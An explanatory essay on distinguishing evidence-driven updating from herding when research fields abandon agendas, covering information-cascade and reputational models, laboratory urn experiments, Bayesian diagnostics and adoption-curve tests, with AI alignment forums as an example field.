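# How to tell evidence-driven updating from herding when a research field changes direction

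## Evidence-driven updating and herding, and why they look alike from outside

A method used in a tenth of a field's papers can be down to a twentieth two years later, while another method takes its place. Sometimes researchers switch because they have learned that the old method was worse than they thought, and sometimes mostly because they see others abandon it. A funder or a new student should draw very different conclusions from the two cases, but the usual records of who published what, and when, can look the same in both.

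Evidence-driven updating and herding can produce identical publication counts. Suppose a field publishes 400 papers a year, 40 of them on one method. In one scenario, a group runs a test that the method's supporters expect it to pass. The method fails, the group publishes the failure, and other groups get the same result on their own systems. Two years later, the field publishes 20 papers a year on the method. In a second scenario, nobody runs the test, but two prominent researchers leave for other work without explaining why. Their former students notice, and grant applicants guess that the topic is going out of fashion. Two years later, the field also publishes 20 papers a year on the method.

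Studies that count papers in real sciences also have trouble telling evidence-driven updating from herding. Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, concluded that scientists generally do follow hot topics, and that those with more co-authors or more affiliations tend to follow hotter ones. Several motives could produce this publication pattern. A later comparison across disciplines, *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly* (2016), lists some: a researcher may pick a topic out of interest, because progress looks possible there, because the topic is large, or for a mix of these reasons. Choosing a topic for its size is close to imitation, while choosing it because progress looks possible is closer to following the evidence. But topics often grow large because people are making progress in them, so both motives lead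 researchers to the same topics.

### The terms

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared aim and method that several people pursue over years. A person or group abandons an agenda when they stop working on it or sharply reduce that work. A negative result is a finding that a method or claim fails a test people expected it to pass.

In evidence-driven updating, researchers change what they work on because results or arguments about the agenda itself changed their estimate of its worth. In herding, they change what they work on because others did, and not only because of what they know of the others' evidence. A researcher who reads a colleague's failed replication, finds it convincing and drops the agenda has therefore updated, even though the colleague moved first. If she drops the agenda after seeing only the colleague's new job title, she has herded.

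*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines herding by a counterfactual. An investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but holds back once she learns that they held back (or the other way round). This definition is slightly wider than the one above because it applies whether or not she also saw the others' reasons. It is hard to use in practice because nobody observes what she would have done without knowing the others' decisions.

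### What goes under the name of herding

At least three processes do, and they work differently.

In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own information and copies earlier choices. Everyone starts with a private signal, something they know about an option's worth that others cannot see. A researcher's private signal might be a run of disappointing experiments that she never wrote up. Others see only what she works on next, and they draw inferences from it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that when people choose in sequence, the visible choices eventually outweigh any one person's signal. From then on people copy, and their choices give no new information to those who come after.

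Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) illustrates clearly how herding can harm a group. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the hundred have private signals that B is better. The one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels what she can infer from the first person's choice, so she falls back on general opinion and also goes to A. The third person can learn nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, and all hundred eat at A. Everyone chose reasonably given what they could see, even though the group's combined signals were nearly conclusive evidence for B. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality, because the second person, by ignoring her own signal, withholds it from everyone behind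 her.

Banerjee gives academic researchers who pick a "hot" topic as an example of this kind of influence, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also apply their model to science. They argue that few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so physicists must accept the overall decisions of others, and the adoption of a theory should then depend on the reputation of its early exponents. Neither paper offers data on researchers, so these are only plausible applications of the models.

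In reputational herding, people copy others because being wrong alone damages their standing more than being wrong in company, and they need not infer anything about the option's worth. In Scharfstein and Stein's model (*Herd Behavior and Investment*, 1990), managers who care how the labour market rates them mimic other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda explains in a set of lecture slides (*Reputational Herding*, 2011) that agreement with others looks like ability because able people see pieces of the same truth while the less able see unrelated noise. If the investment then fails, a manager who went along with the rest can blame something nobody could have predicted. A junior researcher could reason the same way about an agenda that her seniors have just left.

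In the third process, people conform simply because they prefer doing what those around them do. These processes differ in how easily they can be reversed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that a cascade rests on very little information, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. Conformity that rests on taste, or on sanctions against deviants, becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. One good public result might therefore bring researchers back to an agenda they left in a cascade, but probably not to one they left because they like working on what their friends work on.

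So copying can be sensible for each person and still leave the field badly informed. The same literature also implies that an observer can learn almost nothing from agreement alone about how people reached it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of a simple model. In the first, each person sees earlier people's private signals as well as their choices, so evidence accumulates and everyone eventually settles on the correct option. In the second, each person sees only the earlier choices, and everyone again ends up behaving alike, though often on the wrong option. The review calls both outcomes a "herd", its term for any lasting uniformity of behaviour, and warns that economists use "herding" in several senses. The two versions differ in how often the crowd is right, but an observer can't use that difference to tell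 them apart without already knowing which research agenda was better.

### Shifts in which nobody copies anybody

In the study of financial markets, Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for cases where people who face similar decisions with similar information make similar choices. In their example, interest rates rise suddenly, stocks become less attractive, and many investors sell at once. From outside, this looks like herding, but each investor is reacting to public news and would have sold without seeing anyone else sell.

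A common shock is an outside event, such as a new model or a funding change, that moves many research groups at once without any of them copying. The resulting spurious herding can overlap with evidence-driven updating. If a new AI model makes an old method visibly useless, the groups that drop the method are reacting to a common shock and also updating on evidence about the agenda. The closure of a large grant programme is also a common shock, but groups that change direction because of it have learned nothing about the agenda's worth.

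Shared incentives have a similar effect, but more slowly. If hiring committees begin to prefer one kind of paper, researchers will drift towards it even if they never look at one another's choices. A borderline case, which Banerjee separates from his own account, arises when work is more valuable because others do related work. An agenda with many researchers has shared code, common datasets and reviewers who understand the problem, so when half the researchers leave, the rest have a practical reason to leave too. They respond to what others did, but they need not infer anything about whether the agenda was sound.

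Groups can also differ in the options they have. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a market where only foreign investors may buy assets abroad. When prospects worsen abroad, foreign investors buy domestic stocks and domestic investors sell to them. This looks like two herds moving in opposite directions, but neither group is herding. The same pattern could appear in AI research when company groups have access to the largest models and university groups don't.

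Finally, composition effects are changes in a topic's share of the field that happen because people enter or leave, not because anyone changes their mind. A large intake of newcomers who all work on something else can halve a topic's share even if no existing researcher switches topics.

Bikhchandani and Sharma thought that separating real herding from shared reactions to public information was "easier said than done and may even be impossible". They advised removing the effect of public information first. If people's choices still move together, cascades, reputation or pay schemes may be the cause, but telling those apart would take data on what people privately expected, which is usually missing. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino later complained, in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, that empirical work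 had just looked for clustered trades and called them herding. They instead fitted a model of what informed traders know to the full record of trades and quoted prices. For one stock in 1995, they estimated that on average 2 percent of traders were herd buyers and 4 percent were herd sellers. This method is a real advance, but it depends on the model being right and on a complete, time-stamped record of every decision, which research fields don't keep.

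### How a sign becomes evidence

What fields do leave behind is a scatter of partial signs. A diagnostic is an observable sign that is more likely under one explanation of a shift than under another. Its strength is its likelihood ratio: the probability of the sign if the field was updating, divided by its probability if the field was herding. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

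Suppose, using invented figures, that people who leave an agenda point to a specific failed test in 80% of updating cases and in 40% of herding cases, since followers also like to have a reason to give. Seeing them point to a failed test then doubles the odds of updating (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). An observer who started at even odds moves to two to one in favour of updating, or a 67% probability. One who started at four to one against updating moves only to two to one against, or 33%.

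A missing sign is also evidence. Here it is missing in 20% of updating cases and 60% of herding cases, a ratio of one third, which lowers the probability of updating from 50% to 25%. The halved share of papers in the invented field has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the probability.

Two signs of strength 2 give a ratio of 4, and so 80%, only if the signs are independent given the explanation. That is, if the field was updating, seeing one sign must not make the other more likely, and the same must be true if it was herding. Both signs then appear together in 64% of updating cases and 16% of herding cases, which is a ratio of 4. But suppose the signs are "she published her reasons" and "she cited the failed test", and everyone who publishes reasons cites the test in the same piece. The second sign then adds nothing, and the observer should still be at 67%. Most real pairs of signs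 will fall between these two cases.

It is easy to greatly overestimate the evidence by counting copied decisions as independent ones. If ten departures are independent and each doubles the odds, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of the ten people were copying the first, the ten departures together only about double the odds.

The 67% figure also depends on updating and herding being the only candidates. If we add a common shock as a third, start each at one third, and assume the sign is as likely under the shock as under updating (80%), updating ends at 40%, herding at 20% and the shock at 40%. Updating is still twice as likely as herding, but it is now more likely false than true. Real shifts can also be mixtures, in which a few people leave because of the evidence and a larger number follow them. The sensible question is then how much of the shift was updating and how much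 was herding.

This arithmetic is simple, but finding the true values of the 80% and the 40% is hard, because it would require a collection of past shifts with known causes.

### AI alignment research and its forums

Those probabilities also depend on how a field publishes. Where journals are the only outlet, a researcher who quits an agenda has few places to say why, so silence means little. AI alignment research is unusual because much of its discussion takes place on two linked websites, the public forum LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) defines the field as the study of how to ensure that artificial intelligence benefits humans, and found that it was growing fast, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum and opened it in October 2018 after a two-month trial. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*,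 Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical work that would also make it easier for new people to start. The forum's own FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains that a forum was chosen over a journal because posts appear immediately, many readers rate them, and links make them easy to share. The bar for content is roughly what one would mention to a colleague in the lab. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. *An Alignment Journal* later announced plans for a journal with philanthropic funding and an editorial board of alignment researchers.

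For anyone trying to diagnose a shift this is a gift, with complications. Reasons for leaving an agenda cost little to publish, so their absence is more telling than it would be elsewhere. But moves are visible within days, so copying is cheap as well. Only 50 to 100 members could post without review when the FAQ appeared, and the same members could promote other people's posts to the forum, so a small group had a large say in what everyone else saw there. (New forum posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, according to another copy of the FAQ, *welcome and faq*, so a count that adds the two sites together counts them twice.)

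Newcomers are most likely to rely on others' choices, since they have the least information of their own. One commenter under the FAQ recalled that when they arrived in late 2021, the first alignment research they tried to read was a sequence called *Embedded Agency*, because it was at the top of the FAQ's reading list.

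## Models of herding and the laboratory tests of them

### A cascade, person by person

The cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues can be solved by hand. In a research setting, people decide one after another whether to work on an agenda. The agenda is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and working on it is worthwhile only if it is good. Each person sees what everyone before them chose and has one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with probability p. Anyone who finds the odds even tosses a coin. In this example, p = 2/3, so a favourable signal doubles the odds that the agenda is good and an unfavourable one halves them.

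The first person has only her signal and follows it. Suppose it is unfavourable and she stays away. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal is also unfavourable, he stays away too. If it is favourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

The third person sees that both stayed away. If the agenda is bad, the first person stays away with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 5/6 (2/3 for an unfavourable signal, plus half of the remaining 1/3 for the coin), so the probability that both stay away is 5/9. If the agenda is good, the two probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability that both stay away is 2/9. The odds are therefore 5 to 2 that the agenda is bad. A favourable signal of her own reduces them to 5 to 4, and she still stays away, though she is only 56% confident that she is right. She would have made the same choice after an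 unfavourable signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from it and also starts from 5 to 2. The same is true of everyone after him, so all the later choices depend on those of the first two people, the second of whom may have tossed a coin.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third person starts afresh, as if she were first.

To find how often the crowd ends up wrong, suppose the agenda is in fact good. After two people there are three possibilities:

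- both join, with probability p(1 + p)/2 = 5/9
- both stay away, with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 2/9
- they split, with probability p(1 − p) = 2/9

After a split, the next pair faces the same three possibilities. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 2/9 from the first pair, plus 2/9 × 2/9 from the second, and so on. The series sums to

[(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] ÷ [1 − p(1 − p)] = (2/9) ÷ (7/9) = 2/7

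or about 29%. A longer line doesn't help. By the tenth person the chance that no cascade has started is already down to about 1 in 1,800, and nobody who comes later adds anything. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others gains very little. If 25 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

The 29% depends on p and on settling ties by coin flip. With signals that are right nine times in ten, the same formula gives 6%, and with signals that are right five times in nine, it gives 43%. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, extends the formula to any way of settling ties. If people always settle ties by following their own signal, wrong cascades fall from 29% to 20%, because the second person's choice then always reveals his signal.

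Banerjee reaches a similar result in a model with many options, only one of which is correct. Some people have no signal, and false signals point to random options. If half the people have a signal and half of those signals are right, then in a third of populations, regardless of size, nobody ever picks the correct option. If everyone had chosen independently, about a quarter would have picked it. He also considers the objection that academia rewards whoever is first. Rewarding originality makes people resist following others for longer, but a good deal of herding remains unless the first discoverer gets much more than the followers.

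### What to look for if the model is right

Choices made after a cascade has begun carry no new information. If a cascade begins once two researchers have left an agenda, later departures add no evidence against that agenda.

People's public choices can also conflict with their private evidence. If a field has wrongly left a good agenda, two thirds of the people who left after the cascade began had favourable signals. They would still tell a survey that leaving was right, as would those with unfavourable signals. After taking the others' choices into account, someone with a favourable signal puts the probability that the agenda is bad at 56%, and someone with an unfavourable signal puts it at 83%. Low confidence is a better clue to herding, because confidence stays the same in a cascade however many people leave, whereas it would rise if people were pooling evidence.

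Since confidence stays low, weak public evidence can undo a cascade. Suppose the odds are 5 to 2 against a good agenda and everyone is staying away from it. Someone then publishes a favourable result that shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, less than one private signal would, so they are now 5 to 3 against. If the next person has a favourable signal, the odds become 6 to 5 in favour, and she joins. If the person after her also has a favourable signal and joins, the odds reach 12 to 5 in favour. A single unfavourable signal can't reverse those odds, so everyone after that joins.

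The weak result made people's choices depend on their private signals again. It did not persuade everyone by itself, since the next person would have stayed away if his signal had been unfavourable. With these numbers, any evidence that shifts the odds by more than a factor of 1.25 has this effect, whether ten people had left or ten thousand. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the effect of occasional public evidence in a line of a thousand people whose signals are right three times in four. With no public evidence, 81% of lines end in the correct cascade. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

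The same fragility means that people who copy others may change direction more often than the facts change. In another example from the same paper, signals are right nine times in ten, and after the hundredth person there is a 5% chance that the better option has changed. People who see only earlier choices switch more than 9% of the time, compared with about 5% for people who could see all the earlier signals. They switch more because they were never very sure of the old choice, so the mere possibility of a change is enough to unsettle them. If a field often reverses itself on weak evidence, its researchers may therefore know little about each other's evidence.

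Cascades should also produce odd local differences, since each community follows its own first few movers. The paper's best example is the removal of children's tonsils, which doctors did for decades without controlled studies. In 1938, doctors in some regions of England did the operation at half the national rate and in others at three times the rate, and differences in medical opinion were the only explanation found. By the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. This fits the model, but the rates alone can't show that doctors were inferring anything from one another. They may have trained under the same teachers or had the same financial reasons to operate.

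### Why visible reasons should weaken a cascade

This happens because people see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people could also see the signals, they would make the same choices until a cascade started. The difference begins with the third person, who stays away despite a favourable signal. Later people cannot learn her signal from her choice alone. If they can also see the signal, they can combine it with earlier ones, and a long enough run of favourable signals will eventually bring people back, even though each person who received one had followed the crowd.

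When a researcher leaves an agenda and publishes her data, others can learn far more from the data than from her departure. This is true even if her data favour the agenda and she left because her colleagues did, as long as she is candid about which of her reasons came from her own work.

Banerjee points out that herding need not arise when people's choices are fine-grained enough to reveal everything they know. If others could see a researcher cut her time on an agenda from 80% to 70%, they could infer that she had received a mildly bad signal about it, whereas a list of who works on what shows only her eventual exit.

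More openness may not always help, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove with an example that releasing a little noisy public evidence before anyone has chosen can make some people worse off. The evidence influences the first choices, which then reveal less about what the first people knew, and this loss can outweigh the gain from the evidence.

Conlon, Healy and Yoon raise a related problem with product ratings. If ratings are more reliable than a buyer's own signal, one or two bad ones can stop everybody from buying, whatever their own signals. Ratings can correct a crowd that is buying a bad product, because the buyers go on producing ratings, but not a crowd that has stopped buying a good one, because no new ratings arrive. Research has the same asymmetry. People who crowd into a poor agenda will produce disappointing results that others can read, but if they abandon a good one, hardly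 anyone is left to produce the result that would bring them back. Openness should therefore be better at ending misplaced enthusiasm than at rescuing an agenda that people dropped by mistake.

### Copying for reputation, and for its own sake

Banerjee contrasts Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputational herding with his own, in which people keep the full return from their choices and have nobody to impress. He also notes that everyone in Scharfstein and Stein's model receives a signal, but some signals are worthless and the people who receive them can't tell. Two people are enough for herding in their model.

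An example with invented numbers shows why. Half of all researchers are able. Two able researchers always get the same signal, while any other pair agrees half the time. A hiring committee sees two researchers judge the same agenda. The committee should put the chance that the second is able at 60% if they agree and 33% if they disagree. The second researcher therefore has a reason to agree with the first whatever her own signal was. Once the committee realises that she would agree in any case, agreeing leaves her rating at 50%, but disagreeing can still lower it.

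Other models assume that people simply prefer to agree. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A Formal Model of Theory Choice in Science*, describe scientists who weigh evidence for a theory together with a wish to conform to their colleagues. In a simple model of this kind, the logarithm of the odds that a scientist picks a theory is

e + c × (share of colleagues for it − share against it)

where e is the strength of the evidence and c the strength of the wish to conform. If c is above 2 and the evidence is balanced (e = 0), the field has two stable states. With c = 3, either 93% of scientists hold the theory or 7% do, and history decides which.

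When evidence for the theory builds up in a field where only 7% initially hold it, support reaches only about 19% at e = 0.41, where scientists who ignored each other would favour the theory by about 60 to 40. A little more evidence removes the low-support state, and support jumps to about 96%. The field seems not to respond to evidence for a long time, and then it responds all at once. An observer who saw only the last step might mistake it for a cascade breaking on weak news. Bikhchandani and colleagues grant that conforming fields can shift like this, but only when they happen to be close to the borderline, whereas cascades tend to stop close to it every time.

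A secret ballot could help distinguish the three mechanisms if people vote after seeing what others chose. In a cascade, anonymity changes nothing, because people copy in order to be right. Under reputational herding, they should vote for what they privately believe. Under conformity, the effect depends on whether they want to agree or only to be seen agreeing. If people vote before seeing anyone else's choice, they can't copy under any of the three mechanisms, which improves the quality of the vote but doesn't help tell the mechanisms apart.

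Dissent by senior researchers does not cleanly distinguish the cascade model from the reputational model, because both suggest that seniors should dissent more often. In the cascade model, someone with a more accurate signal is more inclined to use it, so a well-informed person late in the sequence can break a cascade. In the reputational model, someone with a secure job can dissent at less risk. Seniors usually have both the knowledge and the security. A better test compares the same researcher shortly before and after she gets a permanent post. Her knowledge of the agenda barely changes in those months, so if she begins to dissent, reputation is the likelier explanation. A simple taste for agreement gives no reason to expect any change. The comparison is still imperfect, because a famous researcher may have more standing to lose than an unknown one.

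### Urns and students

Laboratory experiments can test these models because the experimenter supplies the private signals. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, introduced the design that later experiments followed. The experimenter picks one of two urns at random, and each of six people privately sees the colour of one ball drawn from it, which indicates the correct urn two times in three. They then take turns guessing which urn it is, after hearing all the earlier guesses.

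Goeree and colleagues reanalysed part of these data and found that 64% of the lines contained a cascade that lasted to the sixth person, and 27% contained one that broke. More than a quarter of the people whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it, though the theory predicts that none would. Nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it.

Those two percentages change what an observer can learn from a crowd. Suppose people break ranks exactly 25% of the time when their private signal contradicts the crowd and 5% of the time when it agrees, and signals are right two times in three. Then 88% of newcomers will follow the crowd if it is right, and 82% if it is wrong. Each follower shifts the odds by a factor of 1.08 in the crowd's favour, so nine followers provide about as much evidence as one private signal. In the strict model, followers provide no evidence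 at all. Each dissenter shifts the odds by a factor of 1.57 the other way, about as much as six followers.

In a line of six people, a cascade may last to the end only because no one is left to break it. Goeree and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, and paid a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one.

| Signal right | People in line | Lines run | Lines with a cascade that never broke | Cascades per line | Average length |
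| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

The standard theory predicts one cascade per line, lasting for about 17 people in the shorter lines and 37 in the longer ones. Instead, cascades formed, broke and formed again. The breaks were useful because 84% of them came from people whose signals contradicted the crowd. The next person usually followed their own signal too, so choices began to reveal information again. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in more than 21% of cases, while less than 6% of broken correct cascades were followed by a wrong one.

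Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. People lose less, on average, by going against the crowd when their own signal also goes against it, so they are more likely to do it in that case. Everyone knows this and can therefore learn something from every choice, so beliefs converge on the truth in a long enough line. The model matched the number and length of cascades quite well, especially after the researchers allowed for people giving too little weight to what was already known.

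In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, 28 of 30 lines contained a cascade that never broke. Better signals also make a cascade more likely to be correct. So when a real field moves steadily away from an agenda for a long time, the evidence against that agenda may have been good, even if most of the people who left were copying.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that people generally copy too little. Weizsäcker estimated from the data how often each choice would have been correct in each situation, so he did not have to assume that the earlier people had behaved rationally. When following others against their own signal was the better choice, most people did not do it. On average, they gave up their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds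 should have been enough.

Some of this reluctance to copy others may come from a wish to help those who choose later. Christoph March ran two lines of people in parallel and showed later participants the choices of only one. When the incentive to copy was moderately weak, people in the observed line contradicted their own information less often than people in the unobserved line, and so passed more of it on to those behind them. He also found that long laboratory cascades do build up substantial public information, which raised people's earnings.

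In the urn experiments, a run of identical guesses may be a cascade, or people's own signals may simply have agreed with the crowd. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by eliciting beliefs. Each person's signal is a number between −10 and 10, and the task is to guess whether the sum of everyone's numbers is above or below zero. Before seeing her own number, each person states a cutoff. She will guess "above" if her number is higher than the cutoff and "below" if it is lower. If the cutoff is at either end of the range, she would make the same guess whatever her number was, so she is in a cascade. If it is anywhere else, she is still using her own information, even if she ends up agreeing with everybody.

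For perfectly rational people, the first cutoff is 0. It falls to −5 after one choice of A, −7.5 after two and −8.75 after three, halving its distance to −10 each time but never reaching it. A long run of As can therefore develop with nobody in a cascade. If the fourth person then chooses B, her number must be below −8.75, which more than cancels the three As before her, so the fifth person should lean slightly towards B. One informed dissenter can legitimately overturn an entire run, though to an outsider it would look as if people in the field had overreacted to one person.

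These experiments provide little evidence about career pressures, because the participants are mostly strangers who know exactly how good their signals are and face no hiring decisions afterwards. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, came closest to testing the other mechanisms. They repeated the urn experiment with ten people choosing in turn, added a version that paid people for conforming to what others reported, and observed substantial cascades. On balance, the laboratory evidence counts against pure inference as the explanation when researchers keep leaving an agenda for years on weak evidence and nobody dissents, because people who only want to be right keep departing from the majority. Reputation, jobs or a preference for conforming are more likely explanations.

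### Estimating herding without seeing the signals

Financial markets are a harder setting for these models. Chari and Kehoe (2003), in *Financial Crises as Herds*, address two well-known criticisms, that herds vanish from the models once investors can choose how much to invest, and that they vanish once the market sets prices. The reasoning behind the second is that if a run of purchases suggests good news, the price rises, and the next trader no longer gets a bargain by copying the earlier buyers.

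Cipriani and Guarino's estimate that a few percent of traders were herding comes from a model in which some days bring news about the stock and some don't. Informed traders know which kind of day it is, but the market maker who sets the price does not. After a run of purchases, he allows for the possibility that they carried no information and raises the price cautiously. An informed trader knows that they probably did carry information, so she may buy even though her own signal is mildly bad, which Cipriani and Guarino define as herding. Because they can't observe the signals, they look for the values, such as the share of informed traders and the accuracy of their signals, that make the observed sequences of purchases and sales most probable. They then calculate how often traders must have gone against their own signals.

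To do this, they had to assume that any news arrives before the market opens, at most once a day. All of a day's informed trades then respond to the same event, and the order of trades shows who could have learned from whom. If some news broke at noon, many people could buy that afternoon in direct response to it, and the model might count some of those purchases as copying.

Research groups may learn of a failed replication at different times, some from a rumour in March, others from a draft in May and the rest from the published paper in September. A group that leaves in June could be reacting to the draft or to a group that left in April. An estimate of the same kind would require data on when each group heard, which publication dates do not provide.

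### What a research field would have to write down

The deeper obstacle is that fields don't record private signals at all. Goeree and colleagues show that an outsider who sees only the order of choices can always find some set of private signals that makes everyone's behavior rational. Suppose four people choose A, A, A and then B. The first must have had a signal for A. The second and third could rationally have chosen A whatever their own signals, because each either agreed with the first or faced a tie. If they would have chosen A either way, their choices revealed nothing, so a fourth person with a signal for B also faced a tie and could reasonably choose B. The same reasoning applies to any other order. The model does rule out some orders if people who face a tie follow their own signal at least occasionally, but an outsider would have to assume that they do.

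Recording beliefs before discussion would supply some of what is missing. Before and after a group meets to decide whether to continue with an agenda, each member could write down how promising they think it is, what evidence of their own they have, and what they would do if they had to decide alone. If most had privately wanted to stop before the meeting, the decision to stop did not come from copying one another there. If most had wanted to continue and then changed their minds, their notes would show whether they had heard new evidence or only new opinions. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that patients may do well to withhold the first doctor's opinion from the second. Banerjee shows that a large enough population can do better if the first people to choose cannot see one another's choices.

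A researcher's written evidence would be more useful than the probability she assigns. If she gives an agenda a 30% chance, she may be relying on her own experiments, or on having noticed last year that two people she admires had left. Because researchers are always discussing their field, a belief she records before today's meeting already reflects whatever she picked up earlier. In the laboratory, the experimenter also knows that a drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three. Nobody knows how often a researcher's hunch is right, though a field could begin to estimate this if it kept such records for several years and later learned which agendas had succeeded.

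## What the shape of a trend can show

Nobody records private signals, but for many fields there are good records of how many people worked on what each year. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, argued that a curve of such numbers over time contains some evidence about why people changed, even if the observer knows nothing about any individual. He compared three ways a new idea, product or practice might spread, and showed that each leaves a characteristic "footprint" on the curve. People in his models can differ in almost any way, and the observer needn't know how many are quick and how many are slow.

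### How each process bends the curve

In a working paper of the same title, Young begins with a case simpler than any of the three. Everyone has already heard the news, and each person has a constant monthly chance of getting round to acting on it. The number of new adopters then falls from the first month onwards, however much those chances differ, because quick people adopt first and leave the slow ones.

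Departures from a research agenda would follow this curve if a decisive negative result came out on a single day and convinced everyone working on the agenda, and each of them then finished their remaining work at their own pace. But the closure of a large grant programme would produce the same curve. A real wave of departures could also start more slowly than in the model, because researchers who have to finish a paper before they can leave don't have a constant chance of leaving.

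Contagion is the first of Young's three main models. People adopt after contact with someone who has already adopted, or after hearing about the innovation from outside the group, for instance through an advertisement. If p is the share of people who have adopted so far, then

rate of adoption = (λp + γ)(1 − p)

where λ is the strength of contact within the group and γ the strength of outside sources. Dividing the rate by p(1 − p) leaves λ + γ/p, which falls as p rises. If people differ in λ and γ, the most easily reached adopt first, which pushes the ratio down further. Young proves that under contagion the ratio must fall throughout, whatever the mix of people. It follows that growth cannot accelerate after half the group has adopted, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half and the ratio that multiplies it is falling.

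This difference is easy to miss by eye. Young plots two S-shaped curves that look very similar, one from contagion with λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.0025 and the other from a process whose rate is p^1.2 × (1 − p). Between 1% and 50% adoption, the ratio falls from 1.00 to about 0.76 on the first curve but rises from 0.40 to 0.87 on the second. Contagion could not produce the second curve, however much people varied.

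In the threshold model, each person adopts once a certain share of the group has done so. Someone with a threshold of zero goes first, and someone with a threshold of 10% waits until a tenth of the group has moved. People respond to how popular the innovation is and ignore how well it has worked, so this model is the closest of the three to herding. If F(p) is the share of people whose threshold is p or lower, then

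rate of adoption = λ[F(p) − p]

Here λ is the speed at which people act, and F(p) − p is the share who are ready but haven't acted yet. Growth accelerates if each extra 1% of adopters pushes more than 1% of the group over their thresholds, and slows otherwise. Young also assumes that, near zero, higher thresholds are more common than lower ones. Adoption must then start by either slowing down or growing faster than exponentially. It can also stall, as in one of his examples, where thresholds are spread widely around one half. Adoption rises slowly to 50% and stops, because everyone left is waiting for more people to adopt.

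In the learning model, people adopt once the results of earlier adopters persuade them that the benefit exceeds the cost. They see how things turned out for others, which people in the cascade model cannot. In Young's worked version, the evidence that a person needs is

(weight of her prior belief × her initial pessimism) ÷ (results she hears of × true advantage)

Suppose a researcher's prior belief about a method carries as much weight as ten results. She thinks the method's drawbacks exceed its benefits by one unit, but the benefits actually exceed the drawbacks by two. If the whole field used the method, she would hear of five results a year, and it would take (10 × 1) ÷ (5 × 2) = 1 year for her to see the benefits and drawbacks as equal. If only a tenth of the field used it, this would take ten years.

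Adoption driven by learning always slows at the start. The first adopters are optimists who needed no persuading. Suppose there are 40 of them in a field of 1,000, and half of those who are ready act in each quarter. Twenty start in the first quarter, and only ten would follow in the second unless more people became ready. To keep the number at twenty, the first few weeks of results would have to persuade another twenty people immediately. This can't happen in the continuous version of Young's model, where evidence builds up smoothly from nothing, so the rate of adoption must fall at first. It may rise later, and if it does so while growing numbers of others are still joining the people who are easiest to persuade, growth becomes faster than exponential.

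### How well the tests separate learning from copying

To tell updating from herding, an observer mainly needs to distinguish learning, where researchers adopt a method because they have seen enough evidence that it works, from threshold effects, where they adopt it because enough others have. Contagion, where researchers adopt a method after hearing about it from others, matters less because they may do so for good or bad reasons. The adoption curves for learning and threshold effects differ reliably only at the very beginning. Later, both can accelerate, even after half the group has adopted.

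Early data are also the noisiest. In a field that publishes 200 papers a year, a topic that grows from 1% to 2% to 4% has gone from two papers to four to eight, and chance alone moves a count of four by about two in either direction. Even in a perfect record, rapid acceleration from the start would count against learning, but a slowdown would fit both models. Young notes that if people give old results little weight, learning behaves much like a threshold process, because only recent adopters matter.

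Young's main test case is hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that spread across American farms in the first half of the twentieth century. The 2009 article illustrates the method with Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of the seed's adoption. In an earlier paper, *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (2005), Young applied a statistical test to the economist Zvi Griliches's data on the same seed. Learning by farmers who started with different beliefs explained the data considerably better than contagion did.

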